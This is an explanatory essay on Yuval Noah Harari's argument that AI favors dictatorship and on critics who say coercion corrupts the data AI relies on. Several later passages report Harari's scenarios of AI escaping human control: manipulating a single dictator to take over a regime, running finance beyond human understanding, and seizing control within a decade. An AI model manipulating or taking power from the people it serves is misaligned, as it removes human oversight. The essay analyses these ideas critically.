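# Yuval Noah Harari's argument that AI favors tyranny, and the debate over it

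## What Harari argued in 2018

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari published the essay *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* in The Atlantic, an American magazine, in October 2018, as part of a series on whether democracy is dying. Harari argued that democracies outperformed dictatorships in the late 20th century partly because they handled information better, and that artificial intelligence may give that advantage to dictatorships. His critics mainly reply that rulers who frighten people make the information AI depends on less reliable.

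Harari took a doctorate at Oxford in 2002, has lectured in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and has sold more than 50 million books, according to the World Economic Forum's profile page, *Yuval Noah Harari*. He adapted the essay from his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which had come out a few weeks earlier. He had already been making the argument in talks that year. The World Economic Forum's *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018) records his January 24 talk at Davos, which TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) covered at length. He gave a blunter version at the TED conference, titled *Why fascism is so tempting* (2018).

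The argument depends on the way modern AI learns from data. In machine learning, software finds patterns in data, whereas in older programming people wrote the rules by hand. The North Carolina Department of Information Technology's *AI Glossary* defines a machine-learning algorithm as one that builds a model from training data to do a task, such as prediction, without necessarily being programmed for that task. To build a program that spots pneumonia in chest X-rays, for instance, engineers collect X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed, which are the training data, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers agree with the doctors'. Then they test it on new X-rays. Its accuracy depends heavily on how many examples it was trained on and how closely they resemble the new patients' X-rays.

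### The centralization thesis

Harari's central claim, the centralization thesis, is that AI may make it more efficient to concentrate information and decisions in one place than to spread them out. He argues for this in four steps.

1. Democracy and dictatorship are two ways of processing information. A democracy spreads information and the power to decide among many people and institutions, an arrangement known as distributed processing, which markets share. A dictatorship gathers both in one place.
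2. With 20th-century technology it was inefficient to gather too much in one place, because nobody could process it all fast enough to decide well. Harari gives this as one reason why the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States and why its economy lagged.
3. AI can process enormous amounts of information centrally, and machine learning works better when it has more data.
4. So the wish to concentrate all information and power, which was the main handicap of authoritarian regimes in the 20th century, may become their decisive advantage in the 21st.

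On this account, the West succeeded in the Cold War partly because of the technology of the time. Harari made the point more fully in an interview with National Geographic's Simon Worrall, published as *Will Smart Robots Fight Our Wars and Take Our Jobs?* (Worrall, 2018). He rejected the idea that distributed systems always win by some law of nature. He described a pendulum that has swung both ways in history, and suggested that what the Soviets could not do in 1960 would become possible in 2030, given good enough algorithms and enough data. If the problem with Soviet planning was slow calculation, faster calculation should fix it, but the economist Friedrich Hayek, who made the best-known case for decentralization, thought the problem was more fundamental.

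Harari's third step contains two ideas about AI. The first is that computers can process all the information in one place, which would let a dictatorship handle information as well as a democracy already could. To argue that the dictatorship would have an advantage, Harari also needs the second idea, that one large collection of data yields better results than many small ones.

Both of Harari's examples illustrate that further idea. In the first, one country disregards privacy and puts all the information about a billion people into a single database, while another respects privacy and has only partial information on a million. The country with the larger database ends up with much better algorithms. In the second, an authoritarian government requires everyone to have their DNA sequenced and collects the whole population's medical records in one central office. Harari writes that it would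 gain an immense advantage in genetics and medical research over societies that keep medical data strictly private.

An invented example shows why a larger database helps. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, and a gene variant occurs in 10 percent of the population but 30 percent of patients. A database of a million people would hold about 10 cases, and a database of a billion about 10,000. Among 10 patients, a researcher would expect to find 3 carriers, compared with 1 if the variant were unrelated to the disease. But chance alone would produce 3 or more about 7 percent of the time, so anyone checking thousands of variants would get a great many false alarms. Among 10,000 patients, the researcher would expect 3,000 carriers instead of 1,000, a difference too large to be due to chance.

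The advantage shrinks for anything common. If the disease affected 1 person in 100, the million records would hold 10,000 cases, and the other 999 million records would add little to this question. Harari's comparison also changes both the number of people and the completeness of each record, and a state could easily have one without the other.

A bigger difficulty is that both illustrations show strict privacy losing, which is not the same as democracy losing. A parliament could vote to pool medical records for research, and a dictatorship could leave its hospitals' files disorganized. Pooling data gives dictators an advantage only if democracies refuse to do it, or if whoever holds the data also ends up making the decisions. Harari mostly doesn't argue for either condition, although TechTalks reported that at Davos he made the rise of digital dictatorships conditional on democracy failing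 to adapt.

### Governing well and staying in power

If the centralization thesis is right, it supports an efficiency claim, that AI helps dictatorships make better decisions, innovate more and grow faster than democracies. Much of the essay is about a separate control claim, that AI helps rulers stay in power, whether or not they govern well, by making it easier to watch, manipulate and repress people. Harari moves between the two claims without saying so.

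The efficiency claim and the control claim require different evidence. Testing the efficiency claim means comparing dictatorships with democracies, for example on growth or research. The control claim can be tested without that comparison. A ruler who keeps a country poor for fifty years, and whom nobody can remove because the police read every message, would be evidence for the control claim and, if anything, against the efficiency claim.

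Harari came closest to making this distinction himself at TED, where he treated emotional manipulation as a separate danger from efficient central processing of data. He said that a dictator who cannot give people good health care may still be able to make them love him and hate the opposition.

Besides the centralization thesis, the essay describes four routes to tyranny or something like it. One is the loss of jobs. Harari writes that in the 20th century the masses tried to turn their vital role in the economy into political power. Machines then competed with people mainly in manual skills. Now they compete in cognitive skills as well, and he knows of no third kind in which people will always have an edge. He uses chess as a warning. For several years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human and a computer together could outplay a computer alone. In December 2017 Google's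 AlphaZero, after teaching itself the game for four hours, played 100 games against a former computer champion and lost none, and by then human partners had little left to add. If other work goes the same way, a "useless class" might emerge by 2050. Harari reads the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump as early signs, since many of those voters still had political power but feared they were losing their economic worth. This argument is related to the control claim, because a government that does not need people's labor has less reason to fear their anger. But people could lose their economic worth in a democracy as easily as in a dictatorship, and Harari does not explain why those who still have the vote would fail to use it in time.

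Surveillance most plainly supports the control claim. Harari describes the occupied West Bank as a working prototype of a total-surveillance regime. He writes that Israeli microphones, cameras, drones or spy software are likely to pick up Palestinians' phone calls, Facebook posts and journeys. According to Harari, algorithms search this data for threats, and Israel needs surprisingly few soldiers to control about 2.5 million people. In October 2017, he writes, a Palestinian laborer posted a picture of himself next to a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's translation software mistranslated the greeting as "Hurt them." Security forces arrested the man and released him once they realized the mistake.

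Harari suggests that the West Bank may be a primitive preview of what billions of people will go through. The laborer's story also shows that one of the two claims can hold without the other. The software was wrong, but he was arrested anyway. People who know that software scans their posts and sometimes misinterprets them have even more reason to be careful about what they write. An inaccurate system can therefore still be good at keeping people quiet, though nobody could use it to run a health service or plan an economy.

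In Harari's other example of surveillance, which is imaginary, North Koreans might one day have to wear a bracelet that monitors what they do and say, along with their blood pressure and brain activity. Someone whose readings showed anger at a picture of Kim Jong Un could be in the gulag the next day. *A Future Without Free Will*, a set of excerpts from the book, gives the idea behind the bracelet as a formula, in which the ability to hack humans is the product of knowledge of biology, computing power and data. Hacking humans means understanding their feelings and choices well enough to predict and steer them. The KGB could spy on a person every minute of the day, but it had neither the biology nor the computers to work out what that person was thinking or feeling. The bracelet example depends more on future science than any of his others, because blood pressure rises for many reasons and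 a citizen who is terrified of the leader may give much the same readings as one who hates him.

Harari adds that such harsh methods may often be unnecessary, because rulers could manipulate voters instead. Elections would continue while the public decided less and less. Once somebody can manipulate people's feelings reliably, cheaply and at scale, he argues, democratic politics becomes an "emotional puppet show," in which bots find out a person's fears and hatreds and use them to sell a car, a politician or an ideology. At TED he reasoned that a referendum is about how people feel, whatever the wording on the ballot. This too is a claim about control, but the controller need not be a state. When Chris Anderson, his interviewer on stage, suggested that consumers can at least desert a company, Harari replied that whoever controls the data is the real government, and that rising against it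 would be extremely difficult in practice.

Authority might also pass to algorithms without anyone seizing it. People already trust Google for information and directions, and Harari expects them to ask software what to study, where to work and whom to marry. He imagines Anna Karenina asking Siri whether to stay with her husband or elope with Count Vronsky. He thinks elections and free markets might stop making sense once people leave such decisions to machines. This argument fits neither claim well, because the change would not make dictatorships more competent and would help a ruler only if the ruler had some control over the algorithms. It is closer to a worry that democratic institutions could survive but no longer serve a purpose.

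### Hedges, an assumption and remedies

Harari hedged his argument that AI favors centralization. He said that AI "may" swing the pendulum and "might" make centralized systems far more efficient, and he told Worrall that the outcome was not certain. He also said that some new technologies could spread power out, and gave the example of blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly with no central owner. But he called it embryonic, and recalled that enthusiasts had once expected the internet to free people from all centralized systems. He had been less guarded at TED, where he said that the greatest danger to liberal democracy is that information technology "will make dictatorships more efficient than democracies."

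Harari was more confident that AI would help the powerful tighten their control than that it would make dictatorships more efficient than democracies. AI, he wrote, "will almost certainly allow the already powerful to consolidate their power further." Readers who remember only his line about the pendulum mistake which claim he was surer of. He thought the change in relative efficiency might be the biggest and most frightening one, but he was less certain it would happen.

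Harari's confidence about control depends on his assumption that AI will probably always obey its human masters. He saw no particular reason to expect consciousness to come with intelligence, and concluded that people should fear AI's obedience rather than the conscious rebellion that science fiction teaches them to fear. The inference is weak, since software can depart from its owner's wishes without being conscious, as the translation of "good morning" did in a small way. Harari later came to doubt the assumption, and in SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* he called dictatorships far more vulnerable than democracies to a takeover by algorithms.

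As a first remedy, Harari argued that societies must regulate who owns data if they want to keep a small elite from taking all wealth and power. Politics was once a struggle to control land and then machines, he said, and it will now be a struggle to control the flow of data. He admitted that he did not know how to regulate its ownership. Land stays where it is, whereas anyone can copy data endlessly and move it at the speed of light, and it is unclear whether data about a person's DNA belongs to that person, a company, the government or humanity. In *Humanity is on 'the highway to digital dictatorship', says Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview about the book, he said that people have thousands of years of experience regulating land but none regulating data. Nationalizing data would curb the big technology companies, but it would hand the data to governments, and he told the Davos audience that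 he did not think governments were ready for that.

He also wanted people to spend as much money and time on developing the human mind as on improving AI. And he asked for ways to keep distributed processing more efficient than centralized processing. In the TED talk, he had given engineers a similar task, but asked only that distributed processing be at least as efficient.

The plan to break up concentrations of data is hard to reconcile with the plan to keep distributed processing ahead of centralized processing. If machine learning improves with every record in the database, a law that keeps records scattered will make a democracy's algorithms worse, unless engineers find ways to train them on data without gathering it in one place. TechTalks mentioned decentralized AI algorithms as one possibility, and regretted that Harari had not discussed giving people ownership of their own data.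 Harari offered no method. He wrote that neither task would be easy, and that achieving both may be the best safeguard democracy has.

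## The Stanford conversation and Harari's later views, including on China

On April 22, 2019, six months after the essay came out, Harari discussed AI on stage at Stanford University with Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directed the university's new Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Nicholas Thompson, then editor in chief of the technology magazine WIRED, moderated. The audience filled all 1,705 seats, according to The Stanford Daily's *Fei-Fei Li and Yuval Noah Harari discuss humanizing artificial intelligence* (2019).

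### The exchange with Fei-Fei Li

Harari opened with his book's formula for the ability to hack humans, which he now wrote as B × C × D = HH, where B is biological knowledge, C is computing power and D is data. In the transcript, Thompson's *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*, he says an algorithm with that ability could enhance or replace people as well as manipulate them. He gave no way to measure any of the terms, so nobody can calculate with the formula. But because the terms are multiplied, if one is close to zero, the product stays close to zero however large the others grow, so a society that wants to prevent hacking has to hold down only one of the three. Harari chose data because he did not expect anyone to stop research in biology or computer science.

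Harari agreed that AI is not nearly as powerful as some people imagine, but said it only has to know people better than they know themselves, and most people don't know themselves very well. He was 21 when he realized that he was gay, although the signs had been there for years, and he thought even a very stupid AI would have noticed. Li said she was not so sure. Harari then asked what would happen if advertisers or the government learned from an algorithm that a teenager was gay, and the teenager never did.

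Harari described two dystopias. In the first, surveillance capitalism, people hand over their decisions to algorithms, even whom to vote for, without a Big Brother. In the second, a totalitarian state uses biometric sensors to follow everyone 24 hours a day. Harari said that Stalin and Hitler could not have done this, but that it might become possible in 20 or 30 years. Thompson steered the discussion to the first dystopia. When someone in the audience asked how to avoid digital dictatorships, Thompson put the question only to Harari, who repeated that the key was to regulate who owns data.

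Li thought the conversation assumed too much about AI. She called it a nascent technology, complained of the "super-hyping of its capability" and said she didn't know how many decades away the all-powerful version was. She also objected to picturing a world that contained only that AI and the small group who had built it. Bad actors could have done enormous harm with earlier technologies too, she said, but societies have by and large restrained them through laws, moral codes and international cooperation. AI has improved quickly since 2019, which weakens her point about hype somewhat. Her point about restraint doesn't depend on how capable AI is, but it gives little reassurance about the totalitarian dystopia, because there the government that writes the laws is the bad actor.

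Harari feared that a few countries would dominate the rest, as the industrial powers did in the 19th century. Li replied that anyone in the world can now read the papers Stanford researchers post on arXiv, a free online archive, or use the code they put on GitHub, a site for sharing software. She said this made such dominance harder, though not impossible. Harari answered that a person in Yemen, Nicaragua or Gaza can download a paper but has neither the data nor the infrastructure to do much with it. He said the corporations that hold the world's data come from basically two places, and that even Europe has no Google or Tencent of its own.

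He called the pattern "data colonization." In the 19th century Britain took cotton from India and Egypt, made it into shirts in Manchester and sold the shirts back to India, where they drove local producers out of business. Now companies harvest data in Brazil and Indonesia, process it in California or eastern China and sell the finished technology back. Harari said the analogy was not exact. One difference is that Brazil still has its data after a company copies it. The analogy supports the idea that AI concentrates power, but not the idea that AI favors dictatorships, since one of the two hubs is in a democracy.

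Earlier in the evening, Thompson had suggested that a country with strict rules for its engineers might fall behind one with none. Harari feared an arms race and thought it could be worse than the nuclear one. In his view, nuclear weapons had helped to save democracy in the West, because without them Western countries would have had to conscript millions of people to match the Soviet bloc's total mobilization. He thought that countries would use AI all the time, including for surveillance, whereas they have kept their nuclear weapons in reserve. A democracy could therefore give up its freedoms to compete with a dictatorship, even one that is no better governed, which is a danger the 2018 essay did not develop.

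Li disputed how powerful AI was and how few people would control it. She did not address the claim that dictatorships would process information better than democracies, and Harari did not state it explicitly that evening. He came closest when he asked engineers for tools that "inherently work better in a decentralized system," which he called the best defense of democracy. When Thompson asked how to make one, Harari replied, "I'm not an engineer, I don't know." He mentioned blockchain again but couldn't vouch for it.

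Harari also wanted engineers to build an AI "sidekick" that would belong to one person and protect that person from manipulation by other AIs, but he wondered whether this was possible or whether something in the nature of AI always leads to a winner who takes all. The centralization thesis depends on the answer. Li had said, though not as a reply to Harari, that she wanted researchers to develop AI that depends less on data. If they succeeded, whoever owned the largest database would have less of an advantage.

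Stanford HAI's *The Historian and The Technologist* (2019) concluded that the abilities Harari described were decades, if not centuries, away. But he later told SpotMedia that one turning point for him had come before the Stanford talk, when Facebook's recommendation algorithms helped inflame ethnic violence in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. He had just written *Homo Deus*, which discussed AI's dangers as belonging to the distant future, and events moved much faster than he had expected.

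### *Nexus* and the dictator's new subordinate

By July 2023 Harari had another reason to think that AI would hurt democracies more than dictatorships. At a United Nations summit in Geneva he told Thompson, who had moved to The Atlantic, that if people could no longer tell real humans from fake ones, trust would collapse, and free society with it. "Maybe dictatorships will be able to manage somehow, but not democracies," he said, as Fortune (2023) reported. In this argument, dictatorships have less to lose because they never depended on an open conversation among citizens, not because AI makes them better at governing. Harari wanted prison sentences of up to 20 years for developers who let these fake humans operate unchecked.

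Harari returned to the centralization thesis in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. SuperSummary's *Nexus* lists the tenth chapter as "Totalitarianism: All Power to the Algorithms?" In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, Noema's editor in chief, Nathan Gardels, asked him how AI would affect centralized and distributed networks. "We don't know yet," Harari said. He now called the idea that AI could tilt the balance decisively toward dictatorships "one prominent hypothesis." He repeated much of his 2018 reasoning, but presented it as something that "people say" and added that not everybody agrees.

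His explanation of the Soviet collapse had also changed. In 2018 he had stressed that officials at the center could not process information fast enough. In 2024 he repeated this but added that the Soviet system had no mechanism for correcting their mistakes. A democracy has several, such as elections, courts and free media, and if somebody in Washington makes a bad decision, voters can replace that person. Faster computers would have helped Soviet planners process information but would not have given the system a way to correct mistakes. Harari therefore expected what he called "Leninist AI" to make some terrible mistake sooner or later that nobody could correct.

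That is a serious objection to the efficiency claim, though it doesn't refute it. A dictatorship that made far fewer mistakes might still do better than a democracy that made many and corrected them slowly. A dictator can also reverse a failed policy if somebody dares to report the failure.

*Nexus* also attacks what Harari calls the naïve view of information, the belief that more information brings people closer to the truth. He told Gardels that most information is junk. The truth takes work to find and is complicated and often painful, while fiction is easy to produce and can be as simple and flattering as its author likes. This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 argument that whoever has the most data will have the best algorithms. A hospital can avoid the problem because doctors have checked the diagnoses on its X-rays, but a government that wants to know what its citizens think of it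 has no such check.

Harari maintained his claim about control. He told SpotMedia, a Romanian outlet, that the Securitate, the secret police of the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers at its height. Even with roughly one agent or informer for every 50 Romanians, it could not follow everyone all the time. He said phones, cameras and drones could now do the watching, and AI could do the work of the analysts who read the files. He gave Iran as a current example, where, he said, facial recognition cameras identify women who drive without a hijab and the authorities may confiscate their cars.

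But Harari now thought the dictator would be in danger too. He argued that dictators have usually had more to fear from their subordinates than from their people, and that AI could become a subordinate the ruler cannot control. To take over a dictatorship, an AI would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual." An AI that manipulated an American president might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. He told Gardels that his advice to rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Nicolás Maduro was not to rush to embrace AI.

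In 2018 Harari expected AI to obey its masters and worried about what they would do with it. The two fears are connected, because a ruler who replaces hundreds of thousands of informers with software no longer has to worry about the informers' loyalty but depends heavily on the software.

The argument that one center is easier to capture than many is sound but limited, because it assumes that the dictator gives a single AI system real power and that the democracy's courts and press still work. Dictators have long experience of setting subordinates against one another, and they might try the same with AI systems. Harari himself said that elections alone are not enough, and gave Russia and Venezuela as examples. His history is somewhat selective. He is right that no Roman emperor or Soviet premier fell to a democratic revolution, but Ceaușescu fell in December 1989 after mass protests, though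 the army had to change sides first.

The control claim is most of what remains of the thesis after *Nexus*, and even that has changed, because the person at the top may not be the one in control. Harari kept the efficiency claim as a possibility. He told SpotMedia that replacing Soviet-style officials with AI "might" make centralized networks superior, and a few sentences later explained why a dictator should be afraid to try it.

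### What he said in China

In *Nexus*, Harari counts China among history's centralized systems, along with Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Putin's Russia, according to Barcelona City Council's review of the book. He spoke in China at least three times in 2025. He did not repeat the centralization thesis in the first talk, and the Chinese reports of the other two do not mention it.

The first was on March 24 at the China Development Forum, a government-backed conference in Beijing. The transcript, Harari's *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, begins by distinguishing AI from automation. A coffee machine that makes espresso at the press of a button is automatic, but one that has studied its owner for weeks and makes the espresso unasked is an AI, and more clearly so if it invents a new drink the next day. Harari then described a paradox. The people who lead AI development tell him they move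 so fast because they cannot trust their human competitors to slow down. The same people say they could trust the superintelligent AIs they are building, even though humans have thousands of years of experience with one another and almost none with AI.

The developers' two answers are less contradictory than Harari made them sound, because a company can test and adjust its own model but can't do that to a rival. He replied that a machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, so its designers can't be sure what it will become. He concluded that people should build more trust in one another before they build superintelligence.

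In his Beijing talk, Harari said it would be a huge gamble to trust AI agents to remain "our obedient servants." He had given dictators a similar warning the year before, but this time he addressed humanity in general and left out the point that autocrats are the easiest to manipulate. He did not compare dictatorship with democracy.

Two days later he spoke at Peking University with Cheng Lesong, dean of its department of philosophy and religious studies. Harari compared history to therapy and said that nations, like individuals, need to face the dark sides of their past, according to Peking University's *Boom or doom* (2025). That could apply to China, but the university's report does not record him saying so. Cheng closed with the hope that humans would remain irreplaceable because of their emotions. Harari disagreed, arguing that an AI needs only a goal to be effective. A self-driving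 car whose only goal is to reach its destination might ignore pedestrians in its way. Students asked about language, academic disciplines and AI companions.

In Shanghai, on September 11, he came closer to the argument of *Nexus*. He told the Inclusion Conference on the Bund, a technology conference, that advanced societies must prioritize self-correction, and warned that power was shifting from accountable humans to "opaque algorithms we cannot even see." No system that reshapes society should be "launched first, governed later," he said. In *Nexus*, self-correction means courts, a free press and elections that can remove a ruler. In *AI requires compassion, not just speed, historian warns* (2025), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, the illustration is a baby learning to walk. Harari may have said more. A state newspaper's report and a university's account of its own guest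 are both weak evidence of what a speaker left out. The Beijing transcript is better evidence, but it records a single short talk.

In Beijing, Harari gave his hosts a version of his views that they could agree with, and at least one Chinese scholar took up his argument about trust. *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?* (Xiao, 2025), an article on the website of a security institute at Tsinghua University, quotes the talk and applies it to relations between the two governments. Xiao Qian blames much of the distrust on American export controls and on Washington's treatment of China as a rival. Xiao proposes that both sides define the areas where cooperation is impossible, stop expanding them, and begin with less sensitive exchanges, such as talks on safety practices. The article does not discuss whether Chinese citizens can trust a state that uses AI to watch them, or whether AI favors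 one form of government.

### Loss of control and vassal states

In 2026 Harari talked less about dictators and more about humanity losing control to AI itself. Around August 20 he recorded an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor in chief of The Economist, for the magazine's Insider series, according to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI*. According to a Russian translation, ИноСМИ's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he said AI will take over within ten years if the AI race continues to accelerate. But he did not think this was inevitable, and he called it irresponsible for AI company leaders to say it was.

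In the Russian site's own summary, he says that humanity could lose control as early as 2028. The headline of a Chilean report, El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), gives a milder version, that by 2028 "we might have crossed some critical thresholds." This version fits better with his ten-year forecast.

Harari expected AI to take over finance early. Few people understand the bond market even now, because understanding it takes a great deal of data and difficult mathematics, which AI handles easily. He thought people would therefore leave more financial decisions to AI, which would invent instruments more complicated than stocks and bonds, until no human could follow them. In a crash, the AI might tell a president what to do, and nobody would be able to explain the reasons for its advice.

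At Stanford, Harari had said that an honest explanation of why a bank's AI refused someone a loan might include 2,517 data points, most of which would look irrelevant to a human. Li answered that if technologists simply gave people 2,000 numbers, the technologists would have failed, because science has always had to find better ways to communicate its results.

If Harari is right about finance, democracies lose some of the advantage he attributed to them in *Nexus*. Voters can dismiss a minister for a failed policy only if somebody can work out which policy failed. Courts and journalists would also have trouble working that out.

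On October 5 he appeared in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human," he said, in The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He favored using existing AI systems in medicine and transport but giving up the race to superintelligence. His main argument was that no less intelligent entity is known to have controlled a more intelligent one, in history or in evolution.

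His own earlier examples complicate this. He had told Gardels that in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union, nuclear physicists took orders from theologians or ideologues, so their greater knowledge of physics did not put them in charge. But Harari expects the gap in intelligence between humans and AI to be at least as large as the one between chickens and humans, which is much larger than any gap between physicists and theologians.

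When he did discuss governments that year, he focused mostly on the gap between countries with powerful AI and those without it. The Slovenian weekly Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026) summarized him as saying that people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. In October, at the Forum Karlín hall in Prague, he called the United States and China "AI empires," according to Impuls' Czech report *Člověk může být jako kuře. Nepochopí, proč jej AI usmrtí, varuje expert*. Older empires had to hold territory, but a few centers can control data and computing power.

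K-News' *Харари* (2026), a Russian-language digest of the talk, describes how dependence might affect workers. A company in Prague could replace its local lawyer with a digital one from Texas that covers all Czech and European law, answers at once and costs far less. Governments might pay a basic income to people who lose their jobs, but Harari doubted that Washington would ever send checks to unemployed lawyers in the Czech Republic or textile workers in Bangladesh.

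This repeats Harari's 2019 argument about data colonization, with the same two hubs, and the lawyer in Prague would be out of work whether the software came from a democracy or a dictatorship. Harari said the Czechs could become vassals of one of the empires, build their own AI infrastructure, which he thought almost impossible, or act together with the rest of the European Union, which he recommended. His advice that a small democracy join something bigger contrasts with his 2018 request that engineers help distributed systems outperform centralized ones.

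## Why critics say concentrated power spoils its own information

Harari argued in 2018 that whoever gathers the most data will have the best algorithms. His critics reply that a ruler's power distorts the data, because officials send the capital false figures to protect their careers and citizens hide opinions that could get them punished. The ruler's software is then trained on the result.

### Farrell's conjecture

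In *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine*, a November 2019 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, the political scientist Henry Farrell argued that combining mass surveillance with machine learning might make the old weaknesses of authoritarian government worse in China. He was disputing what he saw as the emerging wisdom in Washington, which held that authoritarian governments had always struggled to find out what their people were doing and needed, and that these technologies would solve the problem for China.

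He began with two limits of machine learning. It works in fewer settings than its admirers think, and it can magnify biases already in the data. Policing is a common example of the second. Suppose crime is equally common in two districts of a city, but the police have always sent 60 percent of their patrols to the northern one. Officers find crime wherever they patrol, so about 60 percent of arrests happen in the north. Software that learns from the arrest records will recommend sending 60 percent of patrols there again, and next year's arrests will seem to confirm the advice. If the police then shift even more patrols to the district with more arrests, the gap will grow.

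This happens in democracies too, but residents there can protest and outsiders can point out the mistake. Farrell admitted, though, that people find it harder to organize against an algorithm than against open discrimination. In authoritarian states these corrections are weak, and in extreme cases they barely exist. Officials already hesitate to contradict a leader, and faith in the software gives them another reason to keep quiet. Farrell expected worse discrimination against groups such as the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and planning disasters harder to notice than those of the 20th century. He called the idea "no more than a plausible conjecture."

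*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay in Foreign Affairs, took the argument further. Farrell explained in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that Harari had provoked the 2022 essay. He complained that Harari's own essay had been "warping debate since 2018," but he regularly assigns it to students because it collects so many common mistakes in one place.

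Farrell and colleagues stressed, as Harari did two years later in *Nexus*, that elections and a free press help a democracy find its mistakes. An autocrat who silences critics is safer in the short run but learns less. Their essay gives several examples from China. Beijing long promoted local officials whose regions' economies grew fast, so officials manipulated the growth figures or left debt and pollution for their successors. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases, but it could not help while local officials had reason to leave an outbreak out of it. When a similar illness appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities punished the doctor who first reported it and kept announcing no new cases until important political meetings had ended.

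Machine learning could add to the problem, because a government that trains software to find and delete complaints also deletes the evidence of its own mistakes. Farrell and his co-writers mention speculation that Chinese censors once left many complaints online because the leadership found them useful.

Most of their examples involve ordinary lying and bad incentives, so they show that authoritarian data are often poor, but not that machine learning makes decisions based on those data worse. Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and cited an experiment by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student in San Diego, as the quantitative support they had lacked.

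The essay also argues that there is no good evidence that algorithms could manipulate whole populations, since they struggle even to make shoppers prefer one of two nearly identical products. But this objection relies on experience with recommendation feeds and targeted advertising. The essay came out before ChatGPT, and a chatbot that argues with people one at a time may persuade them in ways that an advertisement cannot.

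### More data and honest data

A larger database does not correct dishonest answers. Suppose 40 percent of a country's people are discontented with their government and half of them hide it. The economist Timur Kuran calls such concealment preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's beliefs in public out of fear or prudence. A survey would then find that 20 percent are discontented. If the government asked a million people at random, the typical sampling error would be about 0.04 percentage points. With a billion people, it would fall to about 0.001 points, but the result would still be 20 points too low.

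The government can't correct the number by doubling it, either, because it doesn't know how many people are lying. A country where 80 percent are discontented and three quarters of them hide it would also produce a reading of 20 percent. The government couldn't tell the two countries apart by collecting more answers of the same kind. It needs answers from people who are less afraid, or some sign of discontent that people can't easily fake. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments do look for better evidence by running opinion polls that only officials may read and setting up petition systems. These work only to the extent that people believe it is safe to be honest.

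Much of the information a state collects doesn't depend on anybody's honesty. Harari's imagined DNA database would still help medical researchers, because people can't change their genes to appear loyal. A central government can also measure electricity use or count trucks from a satellite without asking the governor, and AI makes this cheaper. A dictator with good sensors might therefore be harder to deceive about a province's output than Stalin was, but would still be easy to deceive about what frightened people think or about anything a nervous official has to type in.

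Harari's rule that more data make better algorithms holds when the added examples are accurate, but not when they all carry the same distortion.

### Hayek and the reply from AI

Farrell suggested that authoritarian governments might come to depend on freer societies for accurate information. In response, a reader of his 2023 post recalled an old joke in which communism takes over the world but the Soviets keep Finland capitalist so that they will know what things cost.

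The joke draws on Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Some economists at the time believed a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that no board could get the information, even if nobody lied. Much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers will leave half empty, and someone in a factory knows that a machine is idle. Statistics lose such details because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot."

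That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply that information. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers around the world use less tin without needing to know why. Faster computers alone could not replace prices, because much of the knowledge that prices reflect never reaches a computer.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Hayek's argument to AI in a June 2023 article for Project Syndicate. He stressed that Hayek was writing about how people create information as well as how they use it. For instance, nobody knows how many people on a given street would pay for rye bread until a baker puts some on sale. A central AI could order its own trials, as online shops do, but thousands of bakers risking their own money will probably try things that no planner would think of or approve.

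Acemoglu added that a ruler may have good information and use it badly. About five million Ukrainians died in the famine of the early 1930s, and in his view Stalin knew enough to prevent it but used what he knew to extract as much grain as possible. Farrell and colleagues recount that provincial officials hid the extent of the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 by misreporting the statistics. Better data might have shortened that famine, but on Acemoglu's account it would only have helped Stalin find more grain in Ukraine.

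The best reply to Hayek is *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig. They argue that AI can turn local know-how into a form others can copy, and lets one decision-maker process far more information. The shopkeeper who knew which customers liked peppermint ice cream has lost ground to Walmart's headquarters, where software analyzes sales from every store.

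Their model describes a company's headquarters and its local managers, such as those of a café chain. If only the manager can know the neighborhood, the manager should own the café, because an owner has more reason to learn what the customers want. If AI can pass that knowledge on, headquarters can own all the cafés and coordinate them. For a chain of N similar cafés, the model guarantees that central ownership is better when

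λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs the cafés together, K is the number of cafés headquarters can keep track of, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could obtain without headquarters. In an invented chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.1, λ has to exceed about 5.5 if headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés. AI that lets it keep track of all 100 lowers that threshold to about 1.1.

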